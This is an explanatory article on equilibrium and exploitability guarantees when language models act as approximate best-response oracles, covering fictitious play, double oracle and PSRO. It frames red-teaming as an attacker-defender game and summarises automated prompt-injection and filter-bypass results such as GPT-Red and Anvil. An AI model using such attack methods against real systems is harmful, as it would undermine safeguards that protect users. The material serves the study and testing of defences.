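# Language models as approximate best-response oracles: what happens to equilibrium and exploitability guarantees

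## Games, best responses and exploitability

A common way to judge a defence is to look for something that beats it. Developers test whether a chatbot resists manipulation, or whether a poker program has a weakness, by running a searcher against it. If the searcher finds nothing, they call the chatbot safe or the poker program hard to exploit. The searcher is now often a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. If it finds no winning attack, there may be none, or the model may have missed one. Game-solving algorithms such as fictitious play, double oracle and policy-space response oracles (PSRO) also rely on a search, repeatedly looking for the best reply to the opponent's current strategy. Mathematicians have proved guarantees for such algorithms on the assumption that each reply really is the best one. It is much less clear how far the guarantees hold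 when a language model supplies the replies.

OpenAI has published the largest example so far. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that another model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to hijack its behaviour. They ran this attacker against successive OpenAI models in scenarios modelled on an earlier attack competition. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. This success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defender, and Wallace and colleagues note that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not try.

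The results of a search for exploits can depend heavily on the searcher. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) describes a bug bounty in which human testers spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours attacking a biosecurity filter. They found a severe bypass for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three more. Anvil, an automated attacker that Anthropic built on its Claude models, found more severe bypasses than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity comparisons and tied in the other. In a separate test, Anvil needed 435 requests to find a first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200.

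Even a result of zero successful attacks depends on the test used. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but that the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed attacks on one assistant provide no guarantee against somebody with a more sophisticated approach.

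### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A table of numbers, the payoff matrix, is enough to describe such a game. One player chooses a row i and the other a column j, neither seeing the other's choice, and the entry Aᵢⱼ is what the row player earns. The column player earns −Aᵢⱼ. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the matrix is:

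| Row player's choice | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A pure strategy is a single row or column. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of them. If the row player mixes with probabilities x and the column player with probabilities y, the row player earns on average

u(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ Aᵢⱼ yⱼ.

The same definitions cover games with many moves, such as poker. A pure strategy in these games specifies a move for every situation the player might face, so the matrix becomes enormous.

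A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the opponent. Suppose the column player plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Rock then earns the row player 0 on average, paper earns ¼ and scissors loses ¼, so paper is the best response. A mixture earns a weighted average of those numbers and cannot exceed the highest, so some pure strategy is always among the best responses. An ε-best response earns at most ε less than a best response, so rock is a ¼-best response in this example.

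A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability one third.

Equilibria matter more in two-player zero-sum games than elsewhere, because there they double as worst-case guarantees. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the most the row player can secure against the worst possible opponent equals the least to which the column player can hold the row player:

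max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

This common number is the value of the game, and for rock-paper-scissors it is 0. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, a doctoral thesis on poker-like games, Schmid (2021) shows that the strategies that secure the value are exactly the equilibrium strategies. A player who uses one can announce the probabilities in advance and still expect at least the value against any opponent. However, an equilibrium strategy may not exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform mixture has an expected payoff of 0 even against someone who always plays rock. The guarantee also does not carry over to games with three players or with payoffs that do not sum to a constant. In those games, two equilibria can give a player different payoffs, and players who each choose their part from a different equilibrium may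 all do badly.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

Exploitability(x, y) = (max over x′ of u(x′, y) − u(x, y)) + (u(x, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′)).

The first bracket is the row player's possible gain and the second is the column player's. u(x, y) cancels, leaving the most the row player could earn against y minus the least the row player could earn with x. The result is zero exactly when (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium.

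Suppose two players in rock-paper-scissors always play rock. Every round is a draw, so their average scores are 0, the same as at equilibrium. But either player could gain 1 per round by switching to paper, so the exploitability, which is the sum of these gains, is 2. If both players instead mix uniformly, every alternative also earns 0, so the exploitability is 0. Both pairs have the same average scores, so finding their exploitability requires checking whether each player has a better response.

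Papers report this quantity on different scales, most often a factor of two apart. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, use the sum, as does *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022). *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for game research, calls the sum NashConv and uses "exploitability" for half of it. Schmid does the same, and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also takes the average. On the halved scale, the two rock players score 1. Because of these differences, a replication study, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), had to convert published results to one scale. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses a third convention, which scores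 each player separately by how much the opponent's best-response payoff exceeds the opponent's equilibrium payoff.

ε also has more than one definition. Usually, it means that each player can gain at most ε by deviating, so the two players' gains can sum to 2ε. *Last-Iterate Convergence* requires the sum to stay below ε, which is stricter for the same value of ε.

### Why algorithms rely on best responses

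Finding a best response is easier than finding an equilibrium because the opponent's strategy is fixed. Against a fixed mixture, the row player computes the average payoff of each row and picks the row with the largest. In a game with many moves, Schmid shows that a single pass through the tree of possible positions, from the final outcomes back to the start, is enough. In an equilibrium, each strategy must be a best response to the other, so neither can be fixed first. This is still manageable for a zero-sum game of modest size, because linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, solves it in time polynomial in the size of the game. For general games the problem is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest in a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

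Size is the more pressing obstacle with language. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. Nobody can write down a payoff matrix with that many rows. Ma and colleagues decided against solving their dialogue game directly because they would have had to search the entire vocabulary at each step of every sentence.

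A player can find a best response without knowing the payoff matrix, as long as it can play against the fixed opponent and see the score. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses this fact. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the game becomes a single-agent problem, so standard reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, can search for a good response. Algorithm designers therefore split the work between a best-response oracle and a simple calculation. The oracle is any procedure that takes the opponent's mixture and returns a best response or an attempt at one. It proposes new strategies, and the calculation decides how to mix the strategies found so far. Mixing is necessary because a best response is rarely safe on its own, just as paper beats rock but loses to scissors.

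Finding a best response is still hard, however, because the oracle has to search those 10⁴⁷⁰ texts. Its answer also does not show whether a better text exists.

### The red-teaming game

Red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults, fits this framework if the attacker and the defender are both language models. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker writes a prompt, the defender replies, and a judge model scores the exchange with a number r between −1 and 1. The defender tries to maximize the expected score and the attacker tries to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. Ma and colleagues use a longer version in which the two sides alternate over several rounds and the payoffs add up. A toxic reply gives the attacker a positive payoff and the defender an equal negative one, and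 a non-toxic reply does the reverse.

The attacker moves first, so the two players have very different strategy sets. In the one-round game, an attacker's pure strategy is a prompt. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) sets up the game so that a defender's pure strategy is a rule that fixes a reply to every possible prompt, including prompts no attacker has yet tried.

Suppose that a plain refusal always scores 0 in this game. The defender can then secure 0 by refusing everything, so the value of the game is at least 0. At equilibrium, no prompt can bring the expected score below the value, because the attacker would switch to that prompt. The defender's replies to each prompt therefore score 0 or better on average, which is the basis of Liu and colleagues' safety guarantee. Wen and colleagues object that a good average still allows an occasional harmful reply. They ask for a stricter solution,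 a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender plays a best response to each prompt separately and so never gives a reply that scores below 0. Both results assume that the judge's scores are correct. Training may also never reach either equilibrium, and Wen and colleagues call the exact computation generally intractable for large language models.

If all prompts were harmful, a defender could avoid every unsafe reply by refusing everything, but it would be useless. Liu and colleagues therefore have the attacker rewrite some harmless requests to look suspicious, and the defender loses points for refusing them. Practical reward schemes also tend not to be strictly zero-sum. In *MAGIC*, the attacker earns a bonus for correct formatting, with no matching penalty for the defender. Wallace and colleagues describe their rewards as typically asymmetric, since they check separately whether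 the attack succeeded and whether the defender completed its original task. Von Neumann's theorem does not automatically cover games with such additions.

Exploitability also measures only the worst case, so it can miss large differences between systems. Schmid points out that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Similarly, a chatbot with a single obscure weakness can have the same worst case as one that complies with every harmful request. Red-teamers usually report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts where the judge rates the reply unsafe. This rate distinguishes the two chatbots, but it measures their performance against only one particular attacker.

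### How a language model produces and learns a strategy

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, given the text so far. A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The same input can therefore produce different replies, so in game-theoretic terms the model plays a mixed strategy. The two main ways to change that strategy are prompting and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. Prompting changes only the input. For example, Liu and colleagues have one model play both attacker and defender by giving it different instructions for each role. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters so that replies that earned a high reward become more probable. Ma and colleagues use this kind of training as their best-response step.

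In *MAGIC*, Wen and colleagues train the attacker by freezing the defender, drawing a group of candidate attacks from the same starting request and having a judge score the outcomes. They subtract the group's average from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. If one attack in a group of four earns +1 and the others −1, the successful attack receives a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training makes the successful attack more likely. A further term penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. If all four attacks fail with the same reward, their weights are all zero and the group gives no direction for improvement. An attack that the model almost never writes will therefore almost never be reinforced, even if it would have worked well.

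## How fictitious play, double oracle and PSRO work with a perfect oracle

A perfect oracle finds a good attack even if the attack is improbable. The classical theorems about fictitious play, double oracle and PSRO assume such an oracle. The algorithms differ mainly in which opponent the oracle must beat. Fictitious play uses the opponent's average past play, double oracle uses an equilibrium of the restricted game, and PSRO leaves the choice to the user. This choice strongly affects how fast the algorithm converges, and convergence can be very slow even with a perfect oracle.

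### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. Each player treats the opponent's past choices as if they came from a fixed mixed strategy, and replies to that strategy:

1. In the first round, each player picks any pure strategy.
2. Each player works out the opponent's average strategy, which is the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose each option.
3. Each player asks the oracle for a pure best response to that average and plays it.
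4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3. Whenever they stop, the output is the pair of average strategies.

Julia Robinson proved later in 1951 that the exploitability of the two players' average strategies tends to zero in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Her theorem does not cover the pure strategies the players choose in each round, which may be as easy to beat as "always play rock".

Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the exact course of play in rock-paper-scissors. Both players start with rock and, in a tie, prefer rock to paper and paper to scissors. They then play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last. The exploitability of the averages follows from these counts:

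| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.044 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0044 |

At rounds 9, 36, 81 and every later round of the form t = 9k², the exploitability is exactly 4/(3√t). Reducing it by a factor of ten therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds. The runs lengthen because each new round changes the average less as the history grows. After 900 rounds, a player must repeat the same reply dozens of times before the average changes enough to make a different reply best, and by then the average has overshot the equilibrium.

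*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) reduces the overshooting with a second oracle call. Each player first computes the reply the opponent is about to make, adds it to the opponent's average, and then chooses a best response to the updated average. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability then shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/√t. For zero-sum games in general, the paper proves only the same worst-case bound as for fictitious play.

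Robinson's proof implies only a weak bound. In a game with m rows and n columns, exploitability after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With 100 strategies per player, the exponent is −1/198, so halving the bound takes 2¹⁹⁸ times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was always t^(−1/2) or better, as in rock-paper-scissors, but the first counterexample appeared 55 years later.

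In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, Daskalakis and Pan (2014) studied a game in which both players pick one of n numbers, and the row player earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Several numbers often tie as best responses. Daskalakis and Pan broke these ties in a way that slowed fictitious play, and exploitability then shrank only as t^(−1/n). Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in 2021 that breaking ties by a fixed order of preference instead restores the t^(−1/2) rate in the same game.

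Wang found a counterexample that does not depend on ties. He joined three copies of rock-paper-scissors into a game with ten strategies per player, including one that only sets up the first round. Fictitious play stays in one copy for a long stretch before moving to the next, and the copies interact in a way that cancels each other's progress. Exploitability after t rounds shrinks as t^(−1/3). In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026), Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono extended the idea to every rate t^(−1/k), using (k+1)² − 5 strategies per player, and checked their proof with the proof assistant Lean. Their game with 76 strategies per player has a rate of t^(−1/8), so halving exploitability takes about 256 times as many rounds. After the first round of these games, each player has exactly one best response at every step, so all perfect oracles return the same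 replies and choosing a different one cannot speed up the algorithm.

*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) constructs zero-sum games with many equilibria in which the averages approach the set of equilibria but never settle on one of them. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants low exploitability. Outside zero-sum games, however, fictitious play can fail to converge at all, as Lloyd Shapley showed with a two-player game in which each player has three strategies. Red-teaming rewards often include bonuses for only one side, which make the game non-zero-sum. Robinson's theorem doesn't cover such games, although fictitious play may still converge in some of them.

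### Double oracle

By round 900 of rock-paper-scissors, each player in fictitious play has called the oracle hundreds of times and received only three different strategies. The remaining calls only change how often each strategy appears in the average. Double oracle uses a linear program to set those frequencies and calls the oracle to look for new strategies.

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed the algorithm for a robot that had to cross a building while an opponent placed hidden sensors. The possible paths were too numerous to list, but a standard shortest-path method could find the best path against any fixed mixture of sensor positions. That method served as the robot's oracle. In a general zero-sum game, the algorithm runs as follows:

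1. Start with a list of one pure strategy for each player.
2. Compute a Nash equilibrium (x, y) of the restricted game, in which the players may use only the listed strategies.
3. Ask the oracle for the row player's best response to y and the column player's best response to x, searching the full game both times.
4. If neither reply earns its player more than the player already gets from (x, y), stop and return (x, y). Otherwise, add the replies to the lists and go back to step 2.

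In rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting from rock, the algorithm takes three rounds:

| Round | Strategies on each list | Restricted equilibrium | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Both play rock | Paper | 2 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Both play paper | Scissors | 2 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Both mix uniformly | None earns more | 0 |

Once paper is on both lists, the restricted equilibrium is for both players to play paper, because it beats rock and draws with itself. Switching to scissors would now gain each player 1, so exploitability is still 2. In round 3, every option earns 0 against the uniform mixture, and the algorithm stops. The second round does not lower exploitability, but it supplies a strategy that the final mixture needs.

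The first part of the proof that double oracle always ends at an equilibrium shows that the algorithm stops. If it does not stop in some round, then at least one player, say the row player, has a reply r that earns more against y than x does. This reply cannot already be on the row player's list, because x is a best response to y among the listed strategies. Every round that does not end the algorithm therefore adds at least one new strategy. A game with m rows and n columns has only m + n − 2 strategies left to add after the start, so the algorithm must stop. *CAP-DO* (2026), which describes a method for choosing better starting lists, gives the corresponding bound for such lists of any size.

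When the algorithm stops, the oracle has searched all rows and its best reply earns no more than u(x, y), so no row in the full game earns more against y. Likewise, no column does better for the column player against x. The pair (x, y) is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the full game. This second part of the argument needs a perfect oracle, because an imperfect one could miss a better reply that exists.

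A perfect oracle also lets us measure progress during the run. The row player's best reply to y earns at least the value of the game, and the column player's best reply to x holds the row player to at most that value. The difference between these two payoffs is the exploitability of (x, y). In practice, McMahan and colleagues stop the run once this difference falls below a chosen ε.

In one of their experiments, with a floor plan of 135 by 113 cells and 92 possible sensor placements, solving the whole game by linear programming took 8,713 seconds, while double oracle took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds. Double oracle could leave out most of the robot's possible paths, such as those that loop or lead far out of the way. At least 90% of its running time went into calls to the path oracle.

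### PSRO

A shortest-path program cannot find a best response in poker or a video game. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore adapted double oracle to use learned policies. A policy is a rule that chooses each action from what the player has observed so far, and in PSRO it is usually a neural network. The algorithm has these steps:

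1. Start with one policy for each player, such as one that acts at random.
2. Play matches between every pair of opposing policies and record the average scores in a payoff table.
3. Use a meta-strategy solver to turn the table into a meta-strategy for each player, which is a probability for every policy in that player's population.
4. For each player, hold the opponent's meta-strategy fixed and train a new policy by reinforcement learning. In each training episode, draw the opponent's policy from the meta-strategy.
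5. Add the new policies to the populations, play the missing matches and return to step 3. Stop when the budget runs out or new policies no longer bring a worthwhile gain.

Because step 4 holds the opponent fixed, any reinforcement learning method can serve as the oracle. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), notes that the oracle may also be a search, planning or evolutionary algorithm.

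Estimating payoffs from match results, instead of computing them exactly, requires additional play. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used 3,000 hands to estimate each entry in the payoff table in its experiments on Leduc poker, a small poker game used for research. If each player already has 50 policies and adds one, the table gains 101 entries. One round of PSRO would then need 303,000 hands to estimate the new entries, in addition to those used for training.

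The meta-strategy solver determines which opponent the new policy trains against. Lanctot and colleagues show that several older algorithms are PSRO with a particular solver. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying each solver to rock-paper-scissors with a perfect oracle, starting from rock.

| Weight on the opponent's policies | Resulting algorithm | Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors |
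|---|---|---|
| A Nash equilibrium of the restricted game | Double oracle | 2, 2, 0 |
| Equal weight on every past reply, counting repeats | Fictitious play | Shrinks roughly as 1/√t |
| All weight on the newest policy | Iterated best response | 2 in every round |

Fictitious play has to keep repeated policies in its population because the number of copies determines each policy's weight. After nine rounds, the population has to contain one copy of rock, three of paper and five of scissors. Iterated best response responds only to the latest policy, so it cycles from rock to paper to scissors forever. A fourth method, independent reinforcement learning, puts all the weight on the opponent's policy while that policy is still learning, so the opponent is no longer fixed during training.

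Even with a perfect oracle, an algorithm can miss a strategy it needs if it computes best responses to the wrong opponents. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) show this in *Pipeline PSRO* by adding a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors that earns ⅖ against each of the other three. In equilibrium, both players always play the fourth strategy. A variant called Rectified PSRO trains each policy only against the opponents that it beats or draws with. After finding rock, paper and scissors, it computes a best response to an equal mixture of rock and scissors. Rock earns ½ against that mixture, more than the ⅖ of the fourth strategy, so the oracle returns rock. For the same reason, it returns paper and scissors for the other two mixtures. Rectified PSRO then stops without finding the fourth strategy, although either player could gain ⅖ by using it. Double oracle would compute a best response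 to the uniform mixture of all three, against which rock, paper and scissors each earn 0. The oracle would then return the fourth strategy, and the algorithm would reach the equilibrium one round later.

Lanctot and colleagues saw a drawback in training only against the restricted equilibrium. This equilibrium may give many known policies zero probability, so the new policy never trains in the situations those policies lead to and may play badly in them. To address this, they used a solver called projected replicator dynamics, which gradually raises the weight of policies that score above average but keeps a minimum probability on every policy in the population. The resulting opponent is more varied, but it is no longer exactly the opponent that the double oracle theorem assumes.

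PSRO is the same as double oracle and inherits its guarantee if the solver returns exact equilibria, the payoffs are exact and the oracle is perfect. Bighashdel and colleagues also give a weaker condition for finite games, which requires only that the oracle have some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. In practice, the restricted equilibrium is also approximate, because users rarely solve the restricted game exactly and usually run an iterative solver for a limited time (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026, *Virtual Double Oracle*).

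Virtual double oracle treats the whole process as continuous learning over a growing list of strategies. An earlier algorithm of this kind, online double oracle, raises the weight of strategies that have done well, but resets all weights to be equal whenever a new strategy is added. Virtual double oracle instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have built up had it been available from the start. If two known strategies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new strategy's calculated weight is 3, the three are played with probabilities ⅓, ⅙ and ½. Calculating this weight takes little computation because a strategy's total past payoff equals its payoff against the opponent's average strategy times the number of rounds.

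For online double oracle, exploitability after T rounds is at most on the order of √(k ln k / T), where k is the size of the larger final population. Wang and colleagues improve this to √(k / T) if the loss from inserting strategies grows no faster than k, but their bound covers only deviations to strategies the algorithm has discovered. Both bounds are useful only if k stays small.

### Exponentially many rounds

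Double oracle can need a very large number of strategies. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with a game in which two players each pick a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly one. Equal numbers are a draw. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1.

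Suppose double oracle starts with 0 on both lists. The best response to 0 is 1, because it wins 2 points while any higher number wins only 1. With 0 and 1 available, both players choose 1 in the restricted equilibrium. The next best response is 2, then 3, and so on. Each list grows by one number per round, so the algorithm reaches the equilibrium only when the lists contain all n numbers. Until then, each player could gain 2 by picking the next number, so exploitability stays at 4, the highest possible value in this game, and drops to 0 only in the last round.

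This is consistent with the earlier bound on the number of rounds, which grows with the number of strategies, because a game with a short description can have a vast number of strategies. In Zhang and Sandholm's game, the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. Scoring only requires tracking how the numbers compare so far, which takes a few states per digit. With 20 digits there are 1,048,576 numbers, and each further digit doubles the count. Starting from random numbers does not help much, since the expected number of rounds still grows in proportion to 2ᵏ for k digits.

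The game also shows that the best reply to the current opponent may not be the most useful strategy to add. If the oracle had replied to 0 with n − 1, it would have earned 1 point instead of 2, but double oracle would have reached the equilibrium in the next round. A perfect oracle cannot give that reply when n is greater than 2.

Double oracle can also take many more rounds to reach an exact equilibrium than a good approximation. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, one player picks a string of k binary digits and the other tries to guess it. The exact equilibrium uses all 2ᵏ strings, so double oracle needs exponentially many rounds in k to find it. But after 2t rounds, each player has about t strings and the restricted equilibrium is a 1/t-equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than 1/t by changing strategy. About 200 rounds are therefore enough to bring the possible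 gain down to around 0.01, however long the strings are. But in the bigger-number game, stopping early gives no useful approximation.

Zhang and Sandholm's strongest result, for the bigger-number game, applies to games in which players cannot fully observe the state, and it does not depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. For tree-form games such as poker, their examples require the algorithm to choose unfavourably among tied equilibria. They also observe that in practice double oracle and its variants tend to reach strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games far too large to enumerate. It is an open question how common long sequences of counter-strategies are in games over text.

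### Rising exploitability

Users who cannot wait for double oracle to finish have to stop it early, and the latest pair of strategies may then be worse than the first. In *Anytime PSRO*, McAleer and colleagues give an example with three strategies per player. The entries are the row player's payoffs:

| Row player's choice | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
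| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both players start with their first strategy. The row player could earn 1 by playing row 2 against column 1, and the column player could earn 1 by playing column 2 against row 1, so exploitability is 2. Double oracle adds both second strategies. In the restricted game with two strategies each, the second is better than the first whatever the opponent does, so both players switch to it. But the row player could now earn 2 by playing row 3 against column 2, and the column player could earn 2 by playing column 3 against row 2, so exploitability rises to 4. Once double oracle adds the third strategies, both players can choose them, and exploitability falls to 0.

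Exploitability increases here because the restricted game contains only the replies found so far. The second strategies remove the known weakness, which each opponent could exploit for 1 point, but create a new one worth 2. The new weakness does not affect the restricted equilibrium until the oracle has found the strategies that exploit it. McAleer and colleagues also construct a version with nine strategies per player in which exploitability rises in every round except the last.

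McAleer and colleagues observed similar behaviour in PSRO with learned replies. In a game where players choose points on a two-dimensional surface, exploitability rose many times during training, and PSRO took roughly 5 million episodes to return to the exploitability of its random starting policies. They estimated exploitability by training fresh opponents against saved versions, so the true values may have been higher.

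With a perfect oracle, the user can guard against a bad final round by keeping the best mixture so far for each player, because the oracle's replies reveal the worst-case payoff of every mixture the algorithm has produced. In the three-strategy example, a user who had to stop after the second round would return the first strategies, with an exploitability of 2 instead of 4. Anytime double oracle, which McAleer and colleagues propose, searches in each round for the mixture of known strategies with the highest worst-case payoff against all strategies in the full game, rather than only choosing among past mixtures.

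## How errors in best responses and payoffs carry through to the result

A trained or prompted oracle usually falls somewhat short of the best response, and a payoff table estimated from matches contains sampling noise. Double oracle tolerates small errors of both kinds. Fictitious play is more sensitive because its known convergence proof requires the oracle's errors to shrink towards zero. A low-regret learner needs only a low average error.

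### Double oracle with approximate replies

*Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves that double oracle ends at an ε-equilibrium if every reply is an ε-best response. Its proof treats a version in which only one player's list grows, but the same argument covers both players. Suppose the algorithm stops at the pair (x, y) because the oracle's replies are already on the lists, and let r be the oracle's reply to y.

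1. Since r is on the row player's list and x is a best response to y among the listed strategies, u(r, y) ≤ u(x, y).
2. Since r is an ε-best response, no row in the full game earns more than u(r, y) + ε against y.
3. Therefore no row earns more than u(x, y) + ε, and the row player can gain at most ε by switching.

The same steps apply to the column player. The algorithm must eventually stop, as it does with a perfect oracle. If the user instead stops once the oracle's replies improve on x and y by no more than a tolerance η, each player can gain at most ε + η.

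The lemma limits each player's gain separately, so exploitability can reach 2ε. This happens in the earlier version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that earns ⅖ against each of the other three. Once both lists contain rock, paper and scissors, an oracle with ε = ⅖ may answer the uniform mixture with rock, which earns 0 instead of ⅖, and the algorithm stops with an exploitability of ⅘. With any smaller ε, the oracle must return the fourth strategy, and the algorithm then finds the exact equilibrium.

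The lemma requires a uniform error bound ε that holds for both players and against every opponent mixture the algorithm might produce. The error is measured against the best reply in the full game, even if nobody has found that strategy. An oracle that comes within 0.01 of the best reply's payoff against 99 mixtures but falls short by 1 against the hundredth has ε = 1.

The proof uses only the errors in the last round. Earlier errors affect which strategies the lists contain and how long the run takes, but not the final bound. But users can't tell in advance which round will be the last, and the stopping rule makes a bad last round more likely, because a missed improvement can end the run. Suppose that in each of 30 rounds one player has an improvement to find, and the oracle misses it 5% of the time. The chance of completing all 30 rounds is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Making three independent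 attempts before stopping raises that chance to more than 99%, though repetition doesn't help if the oracle can never produce the missing reply.

An imperfect oracle also makes the gap between the two best-response payoffs an unreliable measure of progress. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020) prove in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* that stopping once this gap is at most ε gives an ε-equilibrium. Here ε is a tolerance chosen by the user, and the proof assumes exact best responses. If each response's payoff may fall short of the best possible payoff by up to e, a measured gap of g shows only that exploitability is between g and g + 2e. For example, if the measured gap is 0.01 and e = 0.2, exploitability could be as high as 0.41.

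### Fictitious play and errors that shrink

In fictitious play, every reply enters the average, so an error in any round can affect the result. In 2000, Ben van der Genugten introduced weakened fictitious play, in which players may use ε-best responses as long as ε shrinks over time. His proof covered only particular schedules for reducing ε. Leslie and Collins (2004), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, proved convergence for a much wider class of processes. In their version, each player's strategy σ changes in round n + 1 according to

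σₙ₊₁ = (1 − αₙ₊₁) σₙ + αₙ₊₁ (bₙ + Mₙ₊₁),

where bₙ is an εₙ-best response to the opponent's current strategy, αₙ₊₁ is the step size and Mₙ₊₁ is a disturbance, such as the randomness from sampling one action out of a mixed reply. Ordinary fictitious play has αₙ = 1/n and no errors or disturbances. Leslie and Collins require three conditions:

- The error εₙ tends to zero.
- The step size αₙ tends to zero, but the sum of all step sizes is infinite. The strategy then settles down but can still move arbitrarily far from a bad start.
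- The disturbances cancel out or fade. Over any stretch of rounds whose step sizes add up to a fixed amount, their weighted sum must tend to zero as the stretch starts later.

Under these conditions, the strategies in a two-player zero-sum game converge to the set of Nash equilibria, no matter how slowly εₙ shrinks. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. In Wang's counterexample, exploitability under fictitious play shrinks only as t^(−1/3), so the t^(−1/2) rate stated in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Ju, Fang and Luo, 2024) does not hold in general.

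The third condition also allows some large errors. With step sizes of 1/n, the oracle may fail completely in some rounds if the share of such rounds tends to zero, because these failures count as disturbances that fade. A constant failure rate of 1% does not meet the condition.

In some procedures, users can reduce the error directly. Leslie and Collins discuss players who use a smoothed best response, which makes better options more likely but doesn't always choose the best one. In the most common form, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where τ is the temperature. With m options, the expected payoff is at most τ ln m below the best, so lowering τ gradually to zero satisfies the first condition. Computing these probabilities requires knowing the payoffs of all m options. A language model's sampling temperature has a similar formula, but it applies to the model's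 token scores instead of payoffs in the game. Lowering it makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely, whether or not they produce a good response in the game.

Most oracles need more computation to make smaller errors. Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, used the theorem for a game between a planner and an adversary who distorts the planner's beliefs about its environment. They note that a straightforward implementation would need more samples each round than the last, because the errors have to shrink to zero. To reduce the computation, they kept one search tree and extended it from round to round. They also built a faster version that lacked the convergence guarantee but performed comparably in their experiments.

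A language model with a fixed prompt and budget has no obvious reason to improve over the rounds, so a constant ε is a more natural assumption. Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026), in *Nash without Numbers*, prove a bound for this case. They study players who can rank their options but cannot put numbers on them, which leads to errors in their replies. The proof applies to errors from any source. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and replies that are always within ε of the best, neither player can gain more than

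(T + 1)/(2T) + ε(T − 1)/(2T)

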